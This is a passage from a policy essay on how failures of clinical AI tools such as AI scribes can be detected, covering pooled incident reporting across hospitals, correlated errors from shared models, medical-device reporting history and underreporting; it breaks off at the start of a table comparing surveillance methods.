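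These thresholds make sense for laws aimed mainly at large-scale harm. Regulators could not read a report on every bad clinic note, and writing them all would overwhelm developers. But everyday failures below the thresholds can add up to a lot of harm, and these incident rules do not require developers to report them. A developer may still look for such failures to keep its customers, but it also has a reason not to look too hard if the results could reduce its sales or be used against it in court.

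### What happens after the output

The main objection to relying on developers is that they seldom learn what happened after someone used an output. If speech recognition turned ibuprofen into nifedipine in the note discussed earlier, the transcript that reached the language model already contained the error. The model's developer could compare the note with the transcript and find that they matched. The recording would expose the error, and the patient's later medical history might, but the developer ordinarily has neither.

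If the language model made the mistake, the developer could find it by comparing the note with the transcript. The developer still wouldn't know whether the doctor corrected the note, whether the patient took the wrong drug or whether the drug harmed her. It could count mismatches but would struggle to tell which ones mattered. An omitted allergy matters more than an omitted remark about the weather, but the importance of some omissions in between depends on the patient.

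Developers can make up for some of this with tests for which they know the right answers. These work well for failures that someone has thought to test for, but developers have released models with faults that their tests missed. Developers can also ask customers to report corrections and outcomes. That would help a great deal, but someone at the hospital would first have to notice the error, and the hospital would need permission to share what may be private medical information.

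Hospitals may not have recorded the harm either. Andrea Downing, president of the patient advocacy group the Light Collective, told the FDA that patients experience AI errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. In her comments, which MedTech Dive quotes, she wrote that these burdens rarely appear in the usual reporting measures. If a hospital doesn't record them, a developer can't learn about them from the hospital.

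When a hospital complains that its AI scribe left an allergy out of a note, the developer may be unable to tell whether the model or something at the hospital caused the omission. Ten similar reports from different hospitals would make a local cause less likely. But the hospitals may have bought their scribes from different integrators, and each integrator may have received only one or two of the reports.

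## The case for pooling reports across many deployers

Reports scattered among integrators are of little use until somebody collects them in one place. Suppose an AI scribe swaps one drug for another in one of every 50,000 notes, and a hospital produces 20,000 notes a year. The hospital can expect an average of 0.4 of these errors a year. If the errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in n notes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate, so the hospital has a 33% chance of having any in a given year. Its chance of having three or more is less than 1%.

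Someone also has to recognize the error. If doctors recognize one case in five, the hospital recognizes one about every twelve and a half years, by which time it will probably have replaced the scribe. A hundred such hospitals write two million notes a year, containing about 40 of the errors, and their doctors recognize about eight. Most of the eight would be the only one their hospital had ever recognized. Each hospital might blame a tired doctor or a bad microphone, but anyone who saw all eight reports together would find those explanations hard to believe.

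This calculation assumes that doctors report every error they recognize. If they report one in ten, the hundred hospitals send an average of 0.8 reports a year, and the chance of getting at least three falls from about 99% to about 5%. Getting back to an average of eight reports a year would take a thousand hospitals.

A hospital that has found no errors in its scribe's notes can use the statistical "rule of three" to estimate how high the error rate could still be. If n checked notes contain no errors, then with 95% confidence the true error rate is below about 3/n. (The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p, the error rate.) After 20,000 clean notes, the hospital can rule out only rates above about one in 6,700. To rule out rates above one in 50,000, it would need 150,000 clean notes, which would take seven and a half years on its own but only four weeks for the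 hundred hospitals together. Notes count only if somebody checked them well enough to catch an error, and the count restarts when the model is updated.

Pooling also helps when a common error becomes slightly more common. By the earlier estimate, a hospital must check about 2,300 notes before an update and 2,300 after it to detect a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2%. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, with the same 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, it must check about 7,700 each time. At five minutes a note, that is about 640 hours of reading per round. If a hundred hospitals shared the work, each would read about 77 notes per round, which takes less than seven hours.

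The hospitals would have to judge the notes consistently. When Fox and colleagues gave reviewers a more lenient instruction, the share of candidate errors they accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Differences in strictness between hospitals do little harm if each hospital is as strict after the update as before. But if a few hospitals change their standards between rounds, that could easily hide a rise of half a percentage point.

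A pool can help with attribution too, because the pattern of errors across hospitals suggests where the fault lies.

| Where errors rise | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| One hospital | Its microphones, patients or settings |
| Customers of one integrator | The integrator's prompts and software |
| Users of one model, through several integrators | The model, or an update to it |
| Users of that model on one cloud host only | The way the host runs the model |

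To use the table, whoever runs the pool has to know which integrator, model and host each report involves. Hospitals often don't know this, so integrators would have to supply it.

### Errors that every hospital shares

Comparing hospitals exposes a fault only if some of them don't have it. Suppose every scribe in a country runs on the same model, which leaves out allergies in 5% of the notes where they belong. A hospital that compares its omission rate with the national average will find that the two match and may well conclude that nothing is wrong. This is correlated failure, in which the same error occurs at many deployers because they use the same model.

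Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organizations making their decisions with one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes it, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organization and still leave society worse off than if they had all used noisier, independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of institutions that share a model as "perfectly correlated". That is a little too strong for scribes, because a language model's answers vary and hospitals have different patients, but the hospitals would still share the model's tendency to make a particular mistake.

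In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) retell the story of Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one employer after another rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Each company had rejected one applicant, which is ordinary, and only Behm saw all the rejections.

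Having hospitals use models from different developers may not avoid this, because those models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One Google model and one model from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

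Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that any claim of excess agreement depends on how often independent models would be expected to agree, and on which models and questions are compared. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models or students would match more than a third of the time. The 60% figure may therefore exaggerate how much the models have in common. For detection, though, it hardly matters why two models make the same mistake, since neither can then catch the other's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers whenever it had made the same error. A hospital that checks its scribe with another company's model could be falsely reassured for the same reason, though this evidence comes from exam questions, which are very different from clinic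 notes.

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the harm of monoculture. Their main argument is that when employers share an algorithm, it changes who misses out on a job but not how many people do. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people end up without one either way. This argument doesn't apply to medical notes, because the number of omitted allergies isn't fixed and rises as a faulty model spreads to more hospitals.

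They also suggest that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes trace back to a single algorithm instead of many different ones. This argument does carry over to the drug swaps. The eight reports form a pattern only because one model made all eight errors. If each of the hundred hospitals had its own model with its own rare mistake, the pool would receive about eight reports a year of unrelated mistakes, and nobody could learn much from them. So although a shared error is harder to find by comparing hospitals, pooling their reports makes it easier to find.

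### Who collects reports now

ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical devices and studies patient safety, is probably the organization best placed to pool reports in US health care. Since 1972 it has run a free, confidential network to which hospitals and clinicians can report problems with medical technology. In August 2026 ECRI explicitly opened the network to errors involving AI, including those caught before they reached a patient. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators, so one doctor's report could help other hospitals.

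The network accepts reports about AI tools in general, so it can cover a scribe even if the FDA doesn't regulate the scribe as a device. But it can't calculate a failure rate from the reports alone, because it doesn't receive a count of all the notes that hospitals wrote. Eight reports might come from a thousand notes or ten million. If reports double, the model may have become worse, more hospitals may have started using it, or more doctors may have heard about the network.

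ECRI's other project may provide some of the missing counts. On 18 November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced a contract with the FDA to develop a way of tracking how AI devices perform in hospitals. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable or contract value. He also said the reporting network had begun to receive reports about AI. ECRI (2026) issued its own announcement on 3 December.

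康 (2026) reports in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data from actual use, and that ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. A public website will show how devices perform, so that regulators, manufacturers and hospitals can spot problems early. The laboratory tests could be especially useful against correlated failure, because a tester who knows the right answer can find an error that all the hospitals share, which a comparison between them would miss. However, testers can look only for errors they have thought of. The contract also covers medical devices (the FDA has authorized more than 1,600 that use AI), so many scribes and other general-purpose tools may fall outside it.

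Radiologists have gone further than most doctors in pooling data. The American College of Radiology, their professional body in the United States, launched a registry called Assess-AI in late 2024. For each scan, it collects the AI's output, the radiologist's final result and details of the examination. The college's *JACR publishes Assess-AI technical framework for ongoing monitoring of clinical Imaging AI* (2026) lists a dozen uses the registry covers, such as finding bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and fractures in the neck. Most of these tools look for one thing, so the registry is more useful as an example of how to monitor general-purpose AI than as a way to monitor it.

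A radiology department can see how often its AI and its radiologists disagree, and whether the disagreements began with a new scanner or a changed protocol. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* gives the example of a change in CT slice thickness, which an individual radiologist might not connect with the AI's mistakes. When the article appeared, four health systems were fully using the registry and dozens more were signing contracts or setting it up.

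The registry also lets a department compare its results with national averages. When the American College of Radiology launched the service, it said the averages would come from other sites using "identical or similar products". Comparing against them is a reasonable way to check whether a department's own scanner is causing problems, but a poor way to find a fault in the product, because the fault would affect the average too. Averages for different products that do the same job would be more useful for finding such faults.

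The College is also starting to accredit radiology facilities that use AI, beginning with ten pilot sites in early 2027. It will assess how they monitor performance and require them to keep an inventory of their AI tools, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The inventories could help a pool identify the users of a faulty product so that they can be warned. Two British medical colleges, for radiologists and for ophthalmologists, also keep registries, but *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes these as directories of products. The radiologists' directory includes some information on where hospitals use each product.

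Vendors can also organize a pool. In August 2026, twelve US health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc, a company that sells AI for reading scans, to share evidence and lessons about governance (Imaging Technology News, *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium*, 2026). A vendor can connect its customers' complaints with changes in its software, which outsiders usually can't do. But it also has a commercial interest in how the group describes any failures.

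### What counts as an incident

Outside medicine, several public databases collect reports on AI of every kind. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares how they work. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and has a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The AIAAIC Repository also takes public submissions, on controversies involving AI and automation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for reports of harm. This is a reasonable way to find scandals, but newspapers are unlikely to report errors such as an AI scribe leaving an allergy out of a patient's notes.

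The databases define "incident" differently. The earlier example, in which a scribe writes nifedipine for ibuprofen and the doctor corrects it before signing, may count as an incident in some databases but not in others.

| Collection | What it covers | Does the corrected error count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Probably, as a near harm |
| OECD monitor | Events in which AI leads to harm | No |
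| AIAAIC Repository | Disruptions or crises that become public and cause or could cause harm | Probably not |
| ECRI's network | Suspected AI errors in health care, including those caught in time | Yes |

Because of these differences, nobody can simply merge the collections and count. A rise in one database may reflect its definition or sources more than any change in AI. Sidhu and colleagues are less worried that databases sort incidents into different categories, since one set of categories may describe causes and another harms. That seems right for research, but a pool needs at least one shared label so that people can recognize when eight reports describe the same error. Otherwise one hospital may file the drug swap under transcription, another under medication safety and a third under user error. The AI Incident Database offers several sets of categories, but nobody has applied any of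 them to all its records.

Report forms differ as well. The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents has a field for the product's software version, while the OECD's framework focuses more on how people were using the system. Both kinds of information are useful, but only the version would help determine from pooled reports whether an update caused a failure.

For rare errors, the most important gap is in collecting near misses, mistakes that could have hurt someone but didn't. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields routinely collect them, whereas AI has no widely adopted system for this. If doctors catch most of a scribe's drug swaps, there will be many more near misses than injuries, and a pattern will take much longer to appear in a pool that accepts only injuries. ECRI's network is a start, but requiring everyone to report every near miss would take a lot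 of hospitals' time and could overwhelm investigators with trivial reports.

Even a complete collection of injuries could miss harm that comes in small amounts. If an AI scribe slightly worsens the notes at 300 hospitals, it is unclear whether to count one incident, 300 or none. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also cite the argument that all incidents should be reported because some harms look insignificant individually but are severe in total. A patient who needs an extra appointment because of a poor note is unlikely to think of reporting an AI incident, and so is her doctor.

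### Errors that nobody noticed

A pool of reports can't contain an error that nobody noticed. If doctors at one hospital never spot a certain kind of omission, doctors at a hundred hospitals probably won't either. An invented drug is easier to see than a missing allergy, so the pool will also make inventions seem more common than they are. MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device problems, also suffers from underreporting.

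ECRI's own survey suggests that hospitals often don't know whether they have missed AI errors. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance, whether they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Of these, 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small to estimate how common errors are nationally, but the share who were unsure is striking because people in these roles are the most likely to hear about errors.

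The best reply is that hospitals can pool logs as well as reports. A log records every use automatically, so nobody has to notice a failure at the time. Assess-AI works this way. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI just writes her own findings, and the registry detects the difference. Since it also records the cases where they agree, it can calculate how often they disagree.

A similar method could work for notes. Suppose that 90% of a scribe's notes mention allergies, and that after an update only 89% do. No doctor would notice the change, but software can count the notes that mention allergies without anyone reading them. By the same formula as before, about 14,800 notes from each period would be enough to detect the drop. One hospital would take about nine months to write that many, and the hundred hospitals together would take about three days. The real numbers would be somewhat higher,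 because notes by the same doctor resemble one another. The drop might also have a harmless cause, such as a change in the mix of visits, so someone would still have to compare a sample of notes with their recordings.

Logs also miss some failures. If a radiologist accepts the AI's wrong answer, Assess-AI records agreement, and the error looks like a success. This could easily happen, since even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Later scans can reveal some of these mistakes. Awais and Rehman suggest that software could search follow-up reports for them, though they warn against treating its results as infallible. And if the scribe has left out allergies since it was first used, its log contains no better period to compare against.

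A simple count would not reveal the drug swap either, because 40 errors are too few to stand out among two million notes. Logs and reports work best together in this case. Once one doctor has reported the swap, every hospital can search its notes for nifedipine and check whether anyone mentioned it during the visit. Evidence from cloud services also suggests that neither source is enough alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

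Logs from AI scribes are harder to share than logs from tools that read scans. Assess-AI collects anonymized details about patients, but a scribe's log contains what patients told their doctors, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities from anonymized data. Hospitals could reduce the risk by running each count or search themselves and sharing only the totals. But to search the notes for drugs that nobody mentioned, they would need the transcripts, and many hospitals will already have deleted them.

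## What medical device reporting shows about relying on users

US hospitals have had to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices since 1991. This requirement has produced more than thirty years of evidence on what happens when a regulator relies on a product's users to report its failures. Most of the devices, which range from thermometers to heart valves, are far simpler than a language model, but a hospital with a faulty pump is in much the same position as one with a faulty AI scribe. In both cases, the hospital didn't build the product, often can't tell why it failed, and may be the only party that knows what happened to the patient.

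### Before hospitals had to report

Congress gave the FDA much wider powers over medical devices in 1976. The agency relied on voluntary reports until December 1984, when it began requiring manufacturers to report, but hospitals could still choose whether to report.

To find out how many device problems hospitals were reporting, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals. The survey covered the most significant problems that staff had had with ten types of device during 1984. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that 99% of the nearly 1,200 problems never reached the FDA. About 9% of the problems had injured someone, and 37% could have caused serious injury or death.

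Hospitals reported about half of the problems to someone outside, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, and mostly by word of mouth. They did so more often if the device was under warranty or a service contract, or if the manufacturer seemed to be at fault. But they reported less than half of the problems that had injured a patient. This pattern makes sense if hospitals report mainly to get a device fixed. A repair doesn't help other hospitals with the same model. GAO thought this communication might be good enough to solve individual problems locally, but that the FDA, which could act much more broadly, almost never heard about them.

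The survey could count only problems that staff already knew about and had connected with a device, so the first three steps of detection had succeeded. Nearly all the information was still lost at the fourth. This was partly because slightly more than half of the health professionals GAO surveyed didn't know that the FDA had a reporting system.

Requiring manufacturers to report problems helped. The FDA received about 18,000 reports a year in the first three years of the new rule, up from about 2,500, according to a later GAO review. But GAO (1989) told Congress that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in a given year. Manufacturers also can't report problems that no hospital has told them about.

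### What the law requires

Congress extended the duty to hospitals in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, and the requirement took effect on 28 November 1991, according to the FDA. The detailed rules are in *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 803), which divides the work as follows.

| Event | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
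| Death | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days | Tells the FDA within 30 calendar days |
| Serious injury | Tells the manufacturer within 10 work days, or the FDA if it doesn't know the manufacturer | Tells the FDA within 30 calendar days |
| Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | No duty | Tells the FDA within 30 calendar days |
| Reportable event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | No separate duty | Tells the FDA within 5 work days |

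Nursing homes, surgery centers and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but physicians' offices, which can include group practices, do not. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A device can contribute to an injury through user error, so a hospital isn't excused from reporting just because a nurse pressed the wrong button. It doesn't have to report if someone qualified to judge, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device didn't contribute.

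The rule is meant to make reporting safe. A report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the hospital caused the harm, and the FDA generally may not publicly reveal which hospital sent it.

Suppose an AI scribe counted as a medical device and wrote nifedipine instead of ibuprofen. If the doctor corrected the draft, the hospital would not have to report the error. The scribe's manufacturer would have to, but only if it learned of the error and thought a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. If the patient took the wrong drug and nearly died, the hospital would have to tell the manufacturer within ten work days of learning that the scribe may have contributed. The ten days would never start if everyone assumed the doctor had picked the wrong drug.

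Hospitals must also have written procedures for identifying events they may need to report. But a reporting deadline starts only once a member of the medical staff has information suggesting that a device played a part in the event. The law therefore mainly compels reporting, the last step of detection, and does much less to make anyone notice a failure or find its cause.

### What hospitals sent

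The Congressional Budget Office expected the new duty to produce about 40,000 more reports a year. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that hospitals and other facilities sent the FDA about 12,700 reports between fiscal years 1992 and 1995, or roughly 3,200 a year, which is 8% of the forecast. Manufacturers sent 91% of all reports the FDA received from 1991 to 1995.

Deaths allow a more direct comparison, because hospitals had to report these to the FDA themselves. Over the four years from 1992, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths and facilities reported 978. An FDA official called the difference of about 5,000 a gross estimate of possible underreporting. It is inexact because the reporting rules differed. Manufacturers had to pass on what health professionals told them even if they believed their device was not at fault, while hospitals had to report only deaths to which they thought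 a device had contributed. But this difference in the rules would need to have had a very large effect to explain a ratio of six to one.

Many hospitals didn't know about the law. The FDA mailed its draft rules to more than 150,000 facilities and individuals in 1992, but a survey in three states the next year found that only 46% of 468 facilities knew about the requirements. Officials suspected that some facilities had lost the guidance or thrown it away, and that new staff had never seen it. Officials and people in the medical community also said that staff feared being held liable, particularly when a user's mistake had contributed to the problem.

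The reports that did arrive were often of little use. Almost half gave no information about what happened to the patient, and at least 57% concerned events that hospitals didn't have to report to the FDA, such as malfunctions that hurt nobody. Meanwhile, the FDA built up a backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports from manufacturers between March 1994 and April 1995, and didn't enter many of them into its system until 1996. The agency had too few staff and reasonably chose to enter deaths and serious injuries first, but this delayed the malfunction reports, which are the most likely to give warning before anyone is hurt.

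Twenty years later, the FDA found similar problems when it inspected 17 hospitals in connection with two devices. One was the power morcellator, a surgical tool that can spread an undetected cancer inside a woman's abdomen. The other was the duodenoscope, an instrument for examining the intestinal tract that is hard to disinfect and has spread serious infections. *FDA investigation finds underreporting of medical device problems*, an article on a law firm's website, reports that the agency chose hospitals where patients had been harmed but its database held no matching report, and found that the hospitals weren't training their staff adequately in the reporting rules. The inspections show that underreporting persisted in cases serious enough to attract national attention, but not how common it was, because the FDA picked hospitals with missing reports.

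Manufacturers now send more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's MAUDE database, according to RAPS. Much of what they report may have started with a nurse or doctor, because the law requires hospitals to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which then reports to the FDA. The public record therefore depends heavily on how well manufacturers report.

### Late, vague and hidden reports

Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million reports that manufacturers first submitted between September 2019 and December 2022. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, manufacturers sent 71.0% of the reports within 30 days of learning of the event and 13.6% late, most of these after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of the late reports. Among reports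 with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk ones, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

For years the FDA let certain manufacturers send periodic summaries instead of individual reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions were reported this way in 2017 alone, in a database that only the FDA could open. A surgeon who had trouble with a stapler could have searched MAUDE, the public database, found few similar reports, and wrongly concluded that his case was unusual.

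The FDA ended the program in 2019, but a study in *The BMJ*, described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026), found that the agency had allowed summaries to continue through unpublished exemptions. In 38% of the summary reports, the manufacturer had chosen "insufficient information" to describe the device's problem. In another 11%, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, so anyone counting reports would have missed nearly 12,000 events.

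A regulator learns little from reading another account of a well-known fault, and trying to read them all can create a backlog, as it did in the 1990s. Summaries can reduce this work, but they help find new faults only if they keep the details that distinguish one fault from another. The same would be true of summaries of AI failures.

### Reports about AI devices

Reports made after sale matter a great deal for AI devices because researchers seldom test beforehand whether the devices help patients. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. Only three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

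The FDA's MAUDE database contains few reports on AI devices. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and July 2023, 655 had no linked report by November 2024. The other 36 had 489 reports, describing 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The lack of reports on most devices could mean that they work well, that few people use them, or that users don't notice or report their failures.

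Recalls help separate these explanations, because a recall shows that a device had a fault worth correcting. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, and 26 of those had no linked report. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a wider search, which looked for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of these devices, and for 22 of those the search found nothing in either source.

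Some of these gaps are probably matching errors, because device names often vary between reports. In other cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault in its own tests before any user encountered it, which would support the view that developers are better placed to detect failures. Either way, the public reports contained no warning about more than half of the recalled devices.

A team led by Tinglong Dai at Johns Hopkins University matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall database in November 2024, according to TechTarget. They found that 60 of the 950 devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, MedTech Dive reports. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, so testing before sale might have caught some of these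 faults.

Users tend to report problems with capturing data more than errors by the algorithm. Between January 2015 and October 2021, MAUDE received at least 266 reports on 25 devices that use machine learning, 184 of them about a single model of mammography machine. In 82% of the 266 reports, the problem was in capturing data, and most of these involved mechanical faults, such as a scanner arm that moved unexpectedly or a part that broke off. Only 25 reports were mainly about an algorithm producing an inaccurate result. A wrong measurement is harder for users to notice than a scanner arm hitting a patient, because it looks like any other number.

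Hospitals and other facilities sent just 11 of the 266 reports. Manufacturers sent 241, and the remaining 14 were voluntary.

Problems with how people used the devices made up 7% of the reports, but 56% of these involved harm, compared with 13% of the reports about the devices themselves. In five cases, people having a heart attack used a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so the manufacturer blamed the users. One user had delayed seeking help because of the result. Someone who looked only for malfunctions would have missed these cases, because the monitor worked as designed.

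Even when a report exists, it may not include enough information to show whether the AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on devices that contain AI. It classified 108 of them (25.2%) as possibly related to the AI and found that 148 (34.5%) had too little information to tell. The share of reports that might be related to the AI could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to about 60%.

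In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. All of the reports lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked a date, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. These missing details make attribution harder.

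Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are unusually bad, since their makers may be more careful about reporting. The way reports are classified can also mislead. Both reports filed as deaths involved the glucose monitor, but according to one, the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing in the other indicated that the device was involved. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly found no problem, and the maker traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software.

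Many AI failures can't appear in a single report. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The tool is badly wrong, but no individual prediction proves it, because a patient with an 80% risk can still turn out to be healthy. A doctor could see such a case every day and have nothing to report. Babic and colleagues argue that the same holds for drift and for errors that fall mainly on one group of patients. They want manufacturers to tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. These reports would make failures easier to attribute, though they depend on the manufacturer knowing that conditions have changed.

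A sudden rise in reports is also hard to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined the TruDi Navigation System, a device used to treat chronic sinusitis. A Johnson & Johnson unit announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the device. In an extract reposted by The Independent Variable (2026), Reuters says that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events since.

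Even spread over five years, 100 reports would be 20 a year, compared with fewer than three a year before. This increase is a good reason to investigate, but surgeons may also have started using the device more often, or become more willing to report problems once they knew it contained AI.

*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that researchers have to screen reports by hand to find the relevant ones, because the systems for naming medical devices have no codes specific to AI. Recording shifts between training data and current patients in the reports, as the AHA has requested, would fill part of this gap.

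### How failures drop out along the way

A failure becomes known outside the hospital only if it passes all four steps of detection. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them for AI.

| Step | Share that passes | Failures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices an odd result | 50% | 500 |
| Someone recognizes it as a failure | 40% | 200 |
| Someone attributes it to the model | 30% | 60 |
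| Someone reports it | 20% | 12 |

None of these percentages is very low, yet only 1.2% of the failures end in a report. A law that made people report every failure they had traced to the model would raise that figure to 6%. Doubling the share that passes each of the first three steps, while leaving the reporting rate at 20%, would raise it to 9.6%. If the percentages are roughly right, a reporting duty can't do much unless hospitals also get better at noticing failures and finding their causes.

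Evidence from devices suggests that the reporting rate at the last step can be far below 20%. In GAO's survey, staff knew about all the problems, but about 1% reached the FDA. At that rate, fewer than one of the 1,000 failures in the table would be reported. The protocol for a review of AI device reports, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, lists reasons for underreporting that apply at different steps: staff don't connect the harm with a device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where people don't usually report.

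The table also treats all failures alike, but real failures differ. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 failures are obvious and half of those lead to a report, while the other 900 are subtle and only one in a thousand of those does. The regulator would then receive about 51 reports, 50 of them about obvious failures. It could easily conclude that subtle failures are rare, although they make up 90% of the total. A similar difference in reporting may explain why so many of the reports on machine-learning devices concerned moving parts.

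### What carries over to general-purpose models

The device evidence probably overstates how often people will notice a language model's failures. In GAO's survey, hospitals named wear or deterioration as the sole or main cause of about a third of the problems. A nurse can see a frayed cable, but a note with a missing allergy looks normal.

Finding the cause of a failure may also be harder with AI scribes. Federal rules provide for a unique identifier that gives a device's version or model, and often its batch or serial number. If ten pumps from one batch fail, investigators can look for what the batch had in common. AI scribes may come without a version identifier, as Fox and colleagues found, so ten hospitals that received the same faulty update might be unable to tell that they had.

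The legal duty to report is also weaker, because 21 CFR 803 applies only to medical devices and many uses of general-purpose models fall outside that category. A company that sorts job applications with a language model has no duty to report under the rule, and neither does a hospital that uses one to draft letters to insurers. An AI scribe may well be exempt too. Even if a product counts as a device, the manufacturer's duty would ordinarily fall on the integrator, not the model's developer.

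In one respect, though, AI is much easier to monitor than a pump or a hip implant, because software can record every input and output. If a pump gives a patient too much of a drug, investigators may have to work out what happened from the pump's settings and people's memories. They can check an AI scribe's note for a missing allergy against the transcript, but only if the hospital has kept the transcript. The device system depends on staff to report because, for most of its history, nobody had such records.

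The reporting system for medical devices had a legal duty to report, trained medical staff and a regulator to receive the reports, but it still lost most of the information. There is little reason to expect purely voluntary reports about AI to do better.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for reports

Reporting systems such as MAUDE are a form of passive surveillance, which depends on people sending in reports. In active surveillance, investigators search records for signs of harm, whether or not anyone has reported it.

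Becton Dickinson, a large device manufacturer, responded to the study by saying that its late reports did not come from delayed customer complaints. The company said it had found the events by searching 2 million service records after an inspection in March 2020, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). The company has an obvious interest in this explanation. But if the explanation is right, the company's files contained many reportable events that its complaint system had not captured, and a rule that punished every late report could discourage manufacturers from searching their old records.

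As a compromise, GAO had suggested in 1986 that the FDA recruit a representative sample of hospitals to report directly to manufacturers, instead of hoping for reports from every hospital. A regulator could train the staff of a few hundred hospitals far more thoroughly than those of several thousand, and could estimate national rates from their reports. The department that oversees the FDA replied that a similar effort around 1980 never fully started because hospitals were reluctant to join and there wasn't enough money. GAO thought that hospitals had become more willing and that the cost might be no higher than the existing system's. Ten years later the FDA was still studying the idea, and some people doubted that a sample would give it all the information it needed.

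Their doubts are justified for rare failures. In the earlier example, a scribe swaps one drug for another about 40 times a year across a hundred hospitals. A sample of five hospitals would average only two swaps a year, and the doctors there might miss both. Five hospitals would be plenty for detecting common failures, such as omissions.

| Method | Who has to notice the failure at the time? | Can it give a failure rate? | Main weakness |
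|---|---|---|---|
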